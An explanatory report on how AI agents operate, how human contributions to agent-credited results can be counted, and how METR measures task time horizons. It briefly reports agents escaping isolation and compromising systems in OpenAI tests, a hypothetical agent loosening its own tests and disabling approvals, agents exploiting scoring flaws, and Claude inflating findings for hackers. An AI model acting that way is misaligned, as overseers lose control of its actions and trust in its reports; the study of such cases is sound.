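# How autonomous AI agents actually operate, and what their human operators do

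## What an AI agent is and where people enter its work

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) that can use tools and runs in a loop. It acts, receives the result, and acts again until the task ends. Companies sell agents that write software, browse the web and do research, and their announcements often credit an agent with having done something "autonomously" or "on its own". Even then, people were nearly always involved. Somebody chose the goal, paid for the computing and gave the software access to a machine or an account, and somebody usually decided that the result was worth showing to others. How an agent runs determines where people can step in.

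### The loop

A language model by itself only writes text. Ordinary software around it turns that text into action, and the basic cycle is much the same from one product to the next. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. A person gives a goal. The software joins it to standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text (the prompt) to the model.
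2. The model produces output, which is either a message for the person or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or opening a file.
3. If the output requests a tool call, the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and produces its next output, which can take the new result into account.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. Control then returns to the person.

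The stopping rule depends on the form of the output, not its quality. The final message may report success, but Bolin notes that it may also be a question for the user. The research agent in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) follows the same rule and stops when the model delivers an answer instead of acting. People have to set any harder limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets developers cap the number of passes through the loop or the money spent, and warns that without a cap an open-ended request can run for a long time.

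Runs also end in unplanned ways. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists several possible endings, including someone pressing the Stop button, the run reaching a spending cap, and a final failure. It also describes a bug in which the software handles an error internally and then records the run as "completed". The evidence comes mostly from one program that Joshi built, so it can't show how common the bug is. Still, the bug is a reason to treat a "completed" log entry as weak evidence that the work got done.

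Sources define a "turn" differently. In Anthropic's documentation, it is one pass through the loop. Bolin and Joshi use the word for everything between a person's message and the return of control to that person, which in Codex can include hundreds of tool calls. An agent that worked "for 200 turns" might therefore have heard from a person once under the first definition or 200 times under the second.

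### What the scaffold adds

The software around the model is called a "scaffold" or a "harness". Some authors use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for what executes the run, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that the two overlap in practice. "Scaffold" here covers both.

The scaffold matters for credit because it changes what a given model achieves. Gertler and colleagues collect several comparisons. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another, or roughly one and six of the 50 tasks. On the hard tasks of CORE-Bench, GPT-4o solved 21.5% with a scaffold made for the benchmark and 6.7% with a general-purpose one. The first comparison did not equalise computing power, which may explain some of the gap. But it would be odd to credit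 the model with all of the better score when engineers had built the better scaffold. Gertler and colleagues also describe a team at OpenAI whose agents produced a codebase of about a million lines, none of them written by hand. Early progress was slow because the agent lacked the tools and internal structure it needed. The human work went into designing the environment, so counting hand-written lines would not capture any of it.

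Scaffolds also supply memory. Codex sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new request, and when the text grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with something shorter. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost when this happens, so rules that must hold throughout belong in a file that the scaffold reloads every time. Scaffolds can also carry notes from one session to the next. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code saves information such as a user's preferences. A user's correction can therefore affect a later session without appearing as an instruction in that session's conversation.

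Many scaffolds let an agent start other agents, usually called sub-agents, which work separately and send back a summary. A model writes their immediate instructions, but the goal still traces back to whoever started the first agent.

Scheduled wake-ups are probably the main reason agents look self-starting. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a coding agent that can start on a timer or when somebody reports a problem. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* sorts these setups by what the person hands over: checking the work, then deciding when to stop, then the trigger, and finally the prompt itself. In the last kind, no human takes part in real time. Yet the article's example begins with a person typing an instruction to check a feedback channel for bug reports every hour, and the routine continues until somebody turns it off. Joshi calls a run "watched" if a person is there to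 answer questions and "unwatched" if not, but someone has still set up the unwatched run.

Permissions determine which actions the agent can take automatically, which wait for a person and which the scaffold refuses. A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the two because one can fail while the other works. For example, an agent inside a perfectly sound sandbox can still destroy work in the one folder it can change.

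### The people in one bug fix

Anthropic's documentation illustrates the loop with a small job in which a person asks Claude to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. On the first pass, the agent runs the project's tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the file and its tests. On the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three succeed. On the fourth, it reports the fix. Nobody needed to type anything between the request and the report, so "the agent fixed it by itself" is a fair description of those four passes, though the fix as a whole involved more people.

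People make much of their contribution before the run. Somebody noticed the failure, decided it was worth fixing and named the file, so the agent didn't have to search for it. Somebody (or an earlier agent) wrote the tests, which define what "fixed" means and let the agent check its own work. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, instructs it and can stop it. Here the operator also chose the tools and limits, and a cap of two passes would have ended this run before the edit. The typed request is only part of what the model receives. Codex puts a description of the sandbox and any standing instructions from the developer and user before the first message. Claude Code also adds its own text, so the agent may follow a rule that the user never wrote.

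During a run, people enter the agent's work when it asks them for something or when they interrupt it. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on a personal-assistant agent, distinguishes requests for permission to use a tool from questions the agent asks when it lacks information. The model receives the answer to a question as if it were the result of a tool call, so someone skimming the record could miss it. In Claude Code, a person can interrupt by pressing a key to cancel the current action or by typing a correction that the model receives before its next step.

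The number of approvals in this run depends on a setting. In Claude Code's Manual mode the agent asks before edits and shell commands, which here means up to three requests: the test command, the edit, and the test command again. If the person has already allowed the test command, one request remains. In Auto mode, where current versions start by default, a separate automated check reviews most actions and blocks risky ones, and the person would probably see no request at all. The agent's actions and the repaired file could be identical in every case. (Whether people read what they approve is another matter.)

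After the run, someone has to decide whether to accept the work. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, an agent submits its change as a "pull request", a proposal for people to review. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, in projects that require approvals, someone other than the person who asked Copilot for the change must approve it. Automated workflows run only after a person clicks to start them, unless the project has turned this requirement off. A reviewer can ask the agent for changes or add code to the same branch, so the final fix may include code from both.

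When a person chooses among an agent's attempts, their contribution is harder to see. Claude Code lets a person rewind to an earlier state, copy a session to try a different approach, or run several sessions in parallel. If someone makes five attempts and publishes the fifth, the published version does not show the judgement that went into choosing it. Anyone counting human interventions has to decide how to treat the four unpublished attempts.

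### Capability, latitude and independence

"Autonomous" can refer to three properties, and people often use evidence for one as evidence for another. Capability is what an agent can complete without help under test conditions. Latitude is how much an operator allows it to do without asking. Independence is how much of a particular result came about without human input.

A strong coding agent in Manual mode has high capability but low latitude, because it must wait for approval before each edit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of the opposite, an agent that has only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised.

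An agent can have high latitude but low independence. Suppose an operator turns off every approval request, then works out the cause of a bug, types the diagnosis into the session and rejects two fixes before keeping a third. The agent had permission to do anything, but the operator did most of the thinking. In Claude Code's Plan mode, the agent has little latitude because it may explore but not edit the source files. If it finds the cause of a bug from a bare request, though, its diagnosis is still highly independent.

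An agent can also work independently and still do poor work. Gertler and colleagues cite a run in which a model, working as a single agent from one prompt, produced a broken computer game in 20 minutes at a cost of $9. With the same prompt and a fuller scaffold of several agents, the same model produced a working game in six hours at a cost of $200.

Understanding how a published result came about requires a record of the agent's run and of what people did before and after it. A benchmark score is evidence only of the agent's capability, and a permission setting only of how much it was allowed to do on its own.

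### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, a concept close to latitude. Their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes five levels of autonomy, each named for the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
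| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and works |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles, signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs, with an emergency off-switch as the only control |

Their "operator" is narrower than the term used above, covering only a user who personally drives the work at level 1. In the broader sense, someone who launches a level 5 agent and walks away is still its operator. Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so an agent's approver is not necessarily human.

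The essay's central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. To show this, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and request the same and vary only the user's role. In their example, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user picks the reports and datasets, and the agent suggests searches and summarises. At level 5, the agent returns a finished report with code and figures. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) take much the same view from an engineering perspective in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describing autonomy as a scaffold setting that operators can adjust for each task or tool.

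This seems right, with two qualifications. First, a difference in level can be trivial in practice. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money on its own with one that needs a single simple approval to do so, and the two pose similar risks despite their different labels. Second, a design decision constrains an agent only if the software enforces it. Joshi checked Crewroom, a scaffold Joshi built, against a 30-item list covering permissions and much else; 11 items held, 14 did not and 5 went untested. Gertler and colleagues describe how an agent that can edit its own scaffold might loosen a test, then give a tool wider access, then disable the approval that governed the tool, ending up with latitude that no one chose at the start.

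### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale from Feng's, based on what the model controls inside the program. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses among functions that developers wrote, and then also decides when to continue. At the top, it creates and runs new code, and the paper argues that nobody should build agents at this level.

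Mitchell and colleagues consider fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and find that risks to people grow as users cede control. Their main argument is about who writes an agent's code. Developers who decide which functions exist can block a dangerous one, for instance by preventing communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own functions can open breaches that no developer foresaw, and actions that are safe individually may be harmful in combination. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and only human cross-checking exposed the error. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy to offset such risks, and favour agents over which people keep some control.

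The strongest reply starts from the paper's definition, which can be read in two ways. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, often in a sandbox, with a stop key and a reviewer at the end. The paper's table puts these agents at the top level, but its prose, which refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", may exclude them. The argument doesn't apply to most agents now on sale if the narrow reading is correct, while on the broad reading it condemns a very common and useful kind of agent, and the claim of no clear benefit becomes hard to defend.

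The second part of the reply is that control doesn't require a person to decide each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that approving every action becomes impossible as chains of actions lengthen. It recommends having people decide at chosen points and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, and that sandboxing can make agents easier to oversee but doesn't suit every agent that must act in the outside world. Anthropic has already moved toward fewer approvals. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check has replaced most per-action approvals, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Feng and colleagues allow that a level 5 agent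 may be justified in a closed environment, or where human involvement would demonstrably make the result worse.

All of this assumes that the outer limits hold, and Mitchell and colleagues have a point about this that the reply does not answer. Gertler and colleagues relay OpenAI's report that its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and some third-party systems. The tests ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. In a later evaluation, a production scaffold and instructions could reduce the measured tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. That figure comes from OpenAI's own preliminary work on a single evaluation. It suggests that a good scaffold makes agents much safer, while the July breach gives reason to doubt that a sandbox alone is enough.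 On this evidence, a general ban on agents that write and run code looks too broad, but the demand that people keep a working way to stop them looks well founded.

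## How to count the human part in a result credited to an agent

The bug fix described above took one typed request, but people had also written the tests, set the limits and decided whether to accept the repair. A company could truthfully report one human input or a dozen. A reader who wants to judge such a report needs to know which inputs the company counted and which of them affected the result. A workable count takes four steps, in this order:

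1. Fix where the run starts and ends.
2. List what people contributed before the run, during it and after it.
3. Find out how many other runs there were, including the failures.
4. For each human input, ask what would probably have happened without it.

### The four steps in practice

Almost any agent can look independent if the run is defined narrowly enough. If the run is taken to start after a week of adjusting the instructions and end before an expert throws out half the findings, it may contain no human input at all. The run most naturally starts when the agent receives its goal and ends when it hands over a result. Human work outside the run still goes on the list, under "before" or "after".

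When several agents work together, the result is the work of the whole group. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents exchanged findings through a shared folder while working on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A team of communicating agents succeeded about as often as four times as many agents working separately, so eight agents matched roughly 32. Crediting the team's result to "an agent" would leave out most of the effort behind it.

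The first list of human inputs should be broad. It should include the kinds of input in the bug fix, plus the choice of data, any examples people supplied and any real-world tests of the result. Some inputs leave no message in the log. Zhou and colleagues describe how developers package procedures and good practice into reusable files called "skills", so that an agent can follow a tested method instead of improvising one. An expert who wrote such a file contributed to every run that loads it, even if they took no part in the run itself.

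Unpublished runs matter because an operator who tries often enough can make an unreliable agent look reliable. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 40 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. An operator who publishes only that success has shown that the agent can do the task, but readers will badly overestimate how often it does.

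How much human judgement goes into selecting the best run depends on how the operator identifies it. Keeping the best of many runs works well when a program can score them. In one of the tasks Park and colleagues set, agents tried to make the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits, and anyone can pick the smallest file that passes the accuracy test. By contrast, a person may need years of training to pick the most promising of 40 biological hypotheses. A published result should include the number of attempts in both cases, but in the second the choice is also a substantial human input.

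The last step, judging how much each human input mattered, is the hardest. An approval that the operator would always have given may only have delayed the work, while one sentence naming the cause of a bug may have determined whether the agent succeeded. The best evidence comes from rerunning the agent without the input, and this takes several runs because the output varies between them. If that is too expensive, it may be possible to tell from the log what the agent was about to do when the person stepped in. Otherwise, whoever assesses the input has to make a judgement and should give the reason for it.

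Inputs can substitute for each other. If two people each gave the same crucial hint, removing either hint changes nothing, but removing both would make the run fail. The answers also don't add up to 100%. There would be no result without a goal, and there might be none without the model, so neither has a natural percentage of the credit.

### One-time and recurring input

A company that spends a month correcting an agent and then leaves it alone for a year has a good case for calling it largely independent, but a count taken in the first month would suggest otherwise. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, deal with this by splitting the total number of human interventions, H, in two:

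H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap is the one-time work of building the agent's capabilities. It covers technical corrections that developers turn into a permanent rule or skill, so that nobody has to make them again. H_run is what people must supply in every run, such as the objective and decisions at major forks. Fei and colleagues count the initial objective as an intervention, although it comes before the agent starts. They argue that combining H_cap and H_run exaggerates how much work the agent creates for people once it is in regular use, and that H_run better measures its continuing autonomy.

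The one-time part, H_cap, can be compared with the per-run part, H_run, by dividing it by the number of runs, N. The average per run is then H_cap/N + H_run. For example, if an operator makes 10 set-up corrections and steps in 3 times during each of 20 runs, the average is 10/20 + 3, or 3.5 interventions per run. The total is 70 interventions, with 13 in the first run if all the set-up corrections were made then.

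Suppose the operator now carries out 40 runs with the same set-up and publishes only the best. The average falls to 3.25, because the 10 corrections are divided among more runs. But the process behind the published result included 130 interventions, plus a choice among 40 candidates that the formula doesn't count. An operator can therefore make an agent look more autonomous by this measure simply by running it more often and discarding more results. Any average of interventions per session has the same problem, so the number of runs behind a published result has to be reported separately.

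H_cap shrinks toward zero only if later runs resemble the earlier ones. An agent that moves from alloys to batteries may need a new round of corrections, and an operator who keeps changing the task may never get to spread that work over many runs.

### What people did in the MatHarness study

MatHarness is a scaffold for computational research on materials. Fei and colleagues tested it by having agents study how molecules that stick to the surface of copper–zinc alloys affect whether zinc atoms gather there. Industry uses these alloys as catalysts for making methanol. Over several weeks the agents made 13,679 tool calls, used about 970 hours of processor time on specialised chips, and wrote a complete manuscript. The record of human involvement is unusually good because people could not edit files directly or steer the agents off the record, so the log should contain every intervention.

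Fei and colleagues list 16 interventions. The last column below applies their definitions to the list.

| Kind of intervention | Number | What people did | Part of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 1 | Set the research objective | H_run |
| Local correction | 3 | Matched calculations to hardware, limited which processes the agents could kill, fixed a restart fault | H_cap |
| Method constraint | 1 | Set a threshold for rejecting distorted structures | H_cap |
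| Goal steering | 2 | Widened the thesis, split the work into two papers | H_run |
| Approval or escalation | 9 | Chose a proposal, released computing time, signed off the final claims and so on | H_run |

That makes 4 one-time interventions and 12 recurring ones. One of the nine approvals also turned a consistency check into a standing rule, so it could be counted as one-time instead, giving 5 and 11. On either count, recurring interventions outnumber one-time ones by more than two to one. Fei and colleagues say that none of the technical faults came back once a skill covered them, but they report a single research campaign, so the figure of 11 or 12 interventions for a second one is a forecast.

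The total of 16 interventions is less informative than the individual items. A person set the threshold for distorted structures, and the automated auditor applied it, removing eight results from the analysis. That one input shaped the whole data set, including the results behind the headline finding that 14 of 17 tested combinations of surface and molecule keep zinc away from the surface. A person also approved computing time for a follow-up on formate, one of the molecules. The auditor agent had noticed that the manuscript's central claim compared two surfaces that differed in how densely formate covered them as well as in shape, and the extra calculations overturned the claim. Each counts as one intervention, but in the formate case the agent had the idea and the person approved it.

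Some events are counted both as human interventions and as the agent's successes. The restart fault is one of the three human corrections, but Fei and colleagues also present it as a case in which MatHarness traced the fault and recovered, and then describe the resulting rule as based on "a one-time human diagnosis". They also list the widening of the thesis, to cover the shape of the surface as well as the molecules on it, as human steering, while their analysis of the run gives it as an example of the system revising its own goal in response to evidence. These descriptions could both be right if an agent proposed the change and a person confirmed it. Still, counting only the successes credited to MatHarness would give a very different impression from counting only the interventions.

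The count of 16 includes only the times people set or changed the agents' course, so it also leaves out work done before and after the run. Experts supplied the knowledge in the skills that the agents loaded from the start, which covered tasks from building surface models to diagnosing failed simulations. After the run, experts verified the manuscript's main claims. The human contribution was therefore a good deal larger than the count indicates. The result is still impressive, since the domain scientists involved estimate that an experienced doctoral researcher would have needed one to two months for a campaign that took MatHarness about two weeks.

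### Inspecting the code instead

Logs like this one are rare, and running an agent to see how much help it needs can be slow and expensive. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Stein, Cihon and colleagues, 2024) proposed scoring the scaffold's code instead. The method scores the code on impact, meaning what the agent can affect, and oversight, meaning how people can control it. The paper demonstrated this on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on selected applications made with it.

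The approach is good at measuring latitude, or what an operator has allowed. If the code sends email without an approval step, an inspector can see that before anyone runs it, and can compare many systems this way with little effort.

Inspecting an agent's code can help with the second step of the count by showing where people could have intervened, but it can't show what they did to produce a particular result. Code that asks for approval looks the same whether the operator studies every request or clicks through them all, and an operator may type a hint every ten minutes even if the code has no approval step. An inspector may find a skill file without learning which expert wrote it or how many failures went into it, and the code contains no trace of runs that somebody deleted. Finding out what people did requires the log and often the people themselves.

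### The CRISPR-like enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, is named for its pattern of repeated DNA. The new system, ART, also has a pattern of repeated DNA. It occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and nobody yet knows what it does.

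About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes, looked more closely at about 3,500 and picked out 20. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* relays Anthropic's account that humans gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to pursue.

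For the initial instructions, Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family and the database and supplied five example enzymes, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Smartmania's Czech report *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* adds that the instructions pointed the agents toward unfamiliar genes next to the enzyme. The instructions did not mention repeats. During the 21-hour run, one supervising agent sent another to examine the DNA beside an odd group of enzymes. That agent read the raw letters, noticed the repeating pattern, measured it, compared it with known systems, and then filed a report for people to review. By this account, no human intervened during the run. Afterwards, people directed further analysis and did all the laboratory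 work.

The dispute began within days. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years without publishing, and had identified the repeats more than a year earlier. They had also shared drafts and analyses with Claude while using it for their work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre suggests that either information about the Copenhagen work reached the model in training, or the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second explanation is more plausible, and does not allege that Anthropic took the work deliberately.

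Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. If one accepts Anthropic's word, this counters the training explanation, but it does little to counter Mestre's preferred explanation that the team closely directed the search, which it could have done without reading users' transcripts.

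Whether ART was new to science and whether the agents found it without being led to it are separate questions that have been confused. Mestre's evidence on the first, the question of priority, is strong. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting the research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes who knows Mestre's work, said that many people in the field knew of these systems. But neither answer settles the other, because someone can rediscover a known thing without help or be led to a new one.

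The session log is the best evidence of how independently an agent worked. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, report that session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by examining the DNA directly. If the instructions did not mention repeats, the agent noticed the key feature without a hint. The hint about neighbouring genes still mattered, because ART includes such a gene and the hint directed agents to the stretch of DNA where the repeats lay. Removing the five examples would probably have changed less, since a capable model could find well-known reverse transcriptases for itself.

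Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, objects that four of the six scientists on the paper are senior molecular biologists, and that agents do well at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". The scientists' expertise enters the run only through the wording of the instructions, the design of the search and the choice of what to follow up, so readers need to see the instructions themselves. The Irish Times notes that Anthropic's scientists did not describe their precise prompts.

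People also presumably chose which of the 20 leading candidates, including ART, deserved laboratory time and an announcement. A full count would require knowing what happened to the other 19 and how many searches were run earlier, perhaps with different instructions or a different enzyme family. The result is much more impressive if this was the first attempt than if it was the thirtieth.

Anthropic could settle a good part of this by experiment. It could repeat the search several times without the hint about neighbouring genes to see how often an agent flags ART, and question the model about these enzymes with no database attached to find out whether it already knew about the repeats. Until someone runs these tests, the fairest description is that people chose where to look and agents noticed something there that nobody had told them to look for. This description is close to the last line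 of Yoon and colleagues' abstract, where they credit the agents with the ability to "initiate biological discoveries", and is more modest than the claim in Anthropic's announcement.

### Eighty to ninety percent of what?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points.

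The percentage of an operation credited to an agent depends heavily on what is counted. In its fuller account, Anthropic applies the figure to tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the operation, and bases it on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. Agents send requests much faster than people can type, so counting steps will nearly always favour the agent. Suppose an operation takes 1,000 steps and depends on six decisions about whether to go ahead. If people perform 150 of the steps and make all six decisions, the agent's share is 85 percent by steps and zero by decisions.

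The MatHarness log shows the same effect with real numbers. People had a hand in both changes to the research goal and approved the budget, the scope and the final claims. But dividing the 16 interventions by the 13,679 tool calls gives a human share of about 0.1 percent. That figure greatly understates how much people directed the project, and it would make the materials agents seem far more autonomous than the hackers' agents.

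In Anthropic's account, the hackers' work included choosing the targets, building the software that directed Claude, approving the move from one stage to the next and deciding which data to take. They also had to deal with unreliable results, because Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or made things up. If they checked those results outside Claude, Anthropic's records would not show that human work. A model provider can count the requests it receives very accurately, but it sees much less of planning meetings, other software and work done by hand, so its estimate of the AI's share may well be too high.

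Critics doubted the claim for other reasons. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, told the technology site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Other security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let outsiders recognise an attack and check a report of it. Tentler's doubt was reasonable at the time, but it is less convincing now that agents work unaided for much longer. The complaint about missing evidence still holds, because outsiders can't repeat the count without logs or traces.

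Even if the figure is exactly right, it measures how much of the work the hackers handed over. It is good evidence that a small team could do the work of a larger one, which matters a great deal to defenders. The four to six decision points are more useful for judging the software's independence, because we can ask what would have happened at each one if nobody had been there to decide. If the software would have stopped and waited, then people controlled the campaign at those points, even if they carried out few of the steps themselves.

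## How to read tests of how long agents can work alone

Whether the hackers' software could have carried on without its operators depends partly on how much work an agent can do before something goes wrong. This is usually measured by how long the same work would take a person. A "time horizon of 16 hours" means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, not that it can be left alone for that long.

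METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose task length because agents often had the skill for each step but failed when they had to string many steps together.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The full method appears in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It has four steps:

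1. METR hires skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow person can't distort much.
2. Agents attempt the same tasks several times each, without human help. A program scores the attempts, and METR converts every score to a pass or a fail.
3. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
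4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR also reads off the length at 80%.

The original set had 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, the agent picks out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A person takes nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, just under an hour to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and eight hours to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from people with about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those would take a person.

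A time horizon measures an agent's capability rather than its independence, because "without human help" applies only to the run itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, before the runs staff choose a scaffold and try the agent on a small, separate set of tasks, adjusting the set-up where it causes spurious failures. Afterwards, reviewers examine any runs that look like cheating, such as an agent exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and rescore them if necessary. People also wrote the tasks, made sure the instructions were complete and decided what would count as success.

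### The formula, with a worked example

The fitted curve gives an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. The other symbol, β, is the steepness of the curve: the larger it is, the faster success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

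p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes, and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. At p = 0.8 the bracket is 1/4, so 70 = 719 × (1/4)^(1/β), which makes β about 0.6. Putting other success rates into the formula gives the last three rows of this table:

| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
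|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The same agent has a time horizon of half a day or five minutes, depending on how often it has to succeed, so a time horizon quoted without its success rate is incomplete.

The bottom rows are not measurements, though, but estimates that depend heavily on the fitted curve. METR showed this by refitting the curve to altered data in which Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered agent does at least as well as the real one on every task, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Under the curve's formula, success on very easy tasks is almost certain, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the estimates for long tasks. With inputs of 9 hours and 2 hours,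 the formula gives a 95% horizon of about 22 minutes, more than four times the figure in the table.

### Task length is not running time

METR says that a time horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person eight hours might take an agent an hour or two.

An agent can also run for a very long time on short tasks. METR gives the example of 1,000 maths problems that take a person an hour each. Solving them all in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split the problems between them. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A company's report that an agent ran for three days is therefore weak evidence of its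 time horizon, and records of how long Claude Code sessions last measure something different again.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean that the agent has an even chance on each task, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the rest. METR found a mixture of the two when it looked at GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning an agent after a failure helps with the mixed tasks, but on the tasks it always fails, rerunning it mostly wastes money unless somebody changes the instructions or gives it a hint.

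### Estimates from 2025 to late 2026

In the 2025 results, the 2019 model GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months over those six years. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of a person's working time between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Progress has been faster since then. METR revised its test in January 2026, adding 73 tasks and removing 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Although the models had not changed, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These shifts shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

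| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

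The first four rows use the January figures. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in March 2026. Only 5 of the test's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and none was longer than 30 hours. To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and Mythos Preview failed few. When METR added the result to its public page in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

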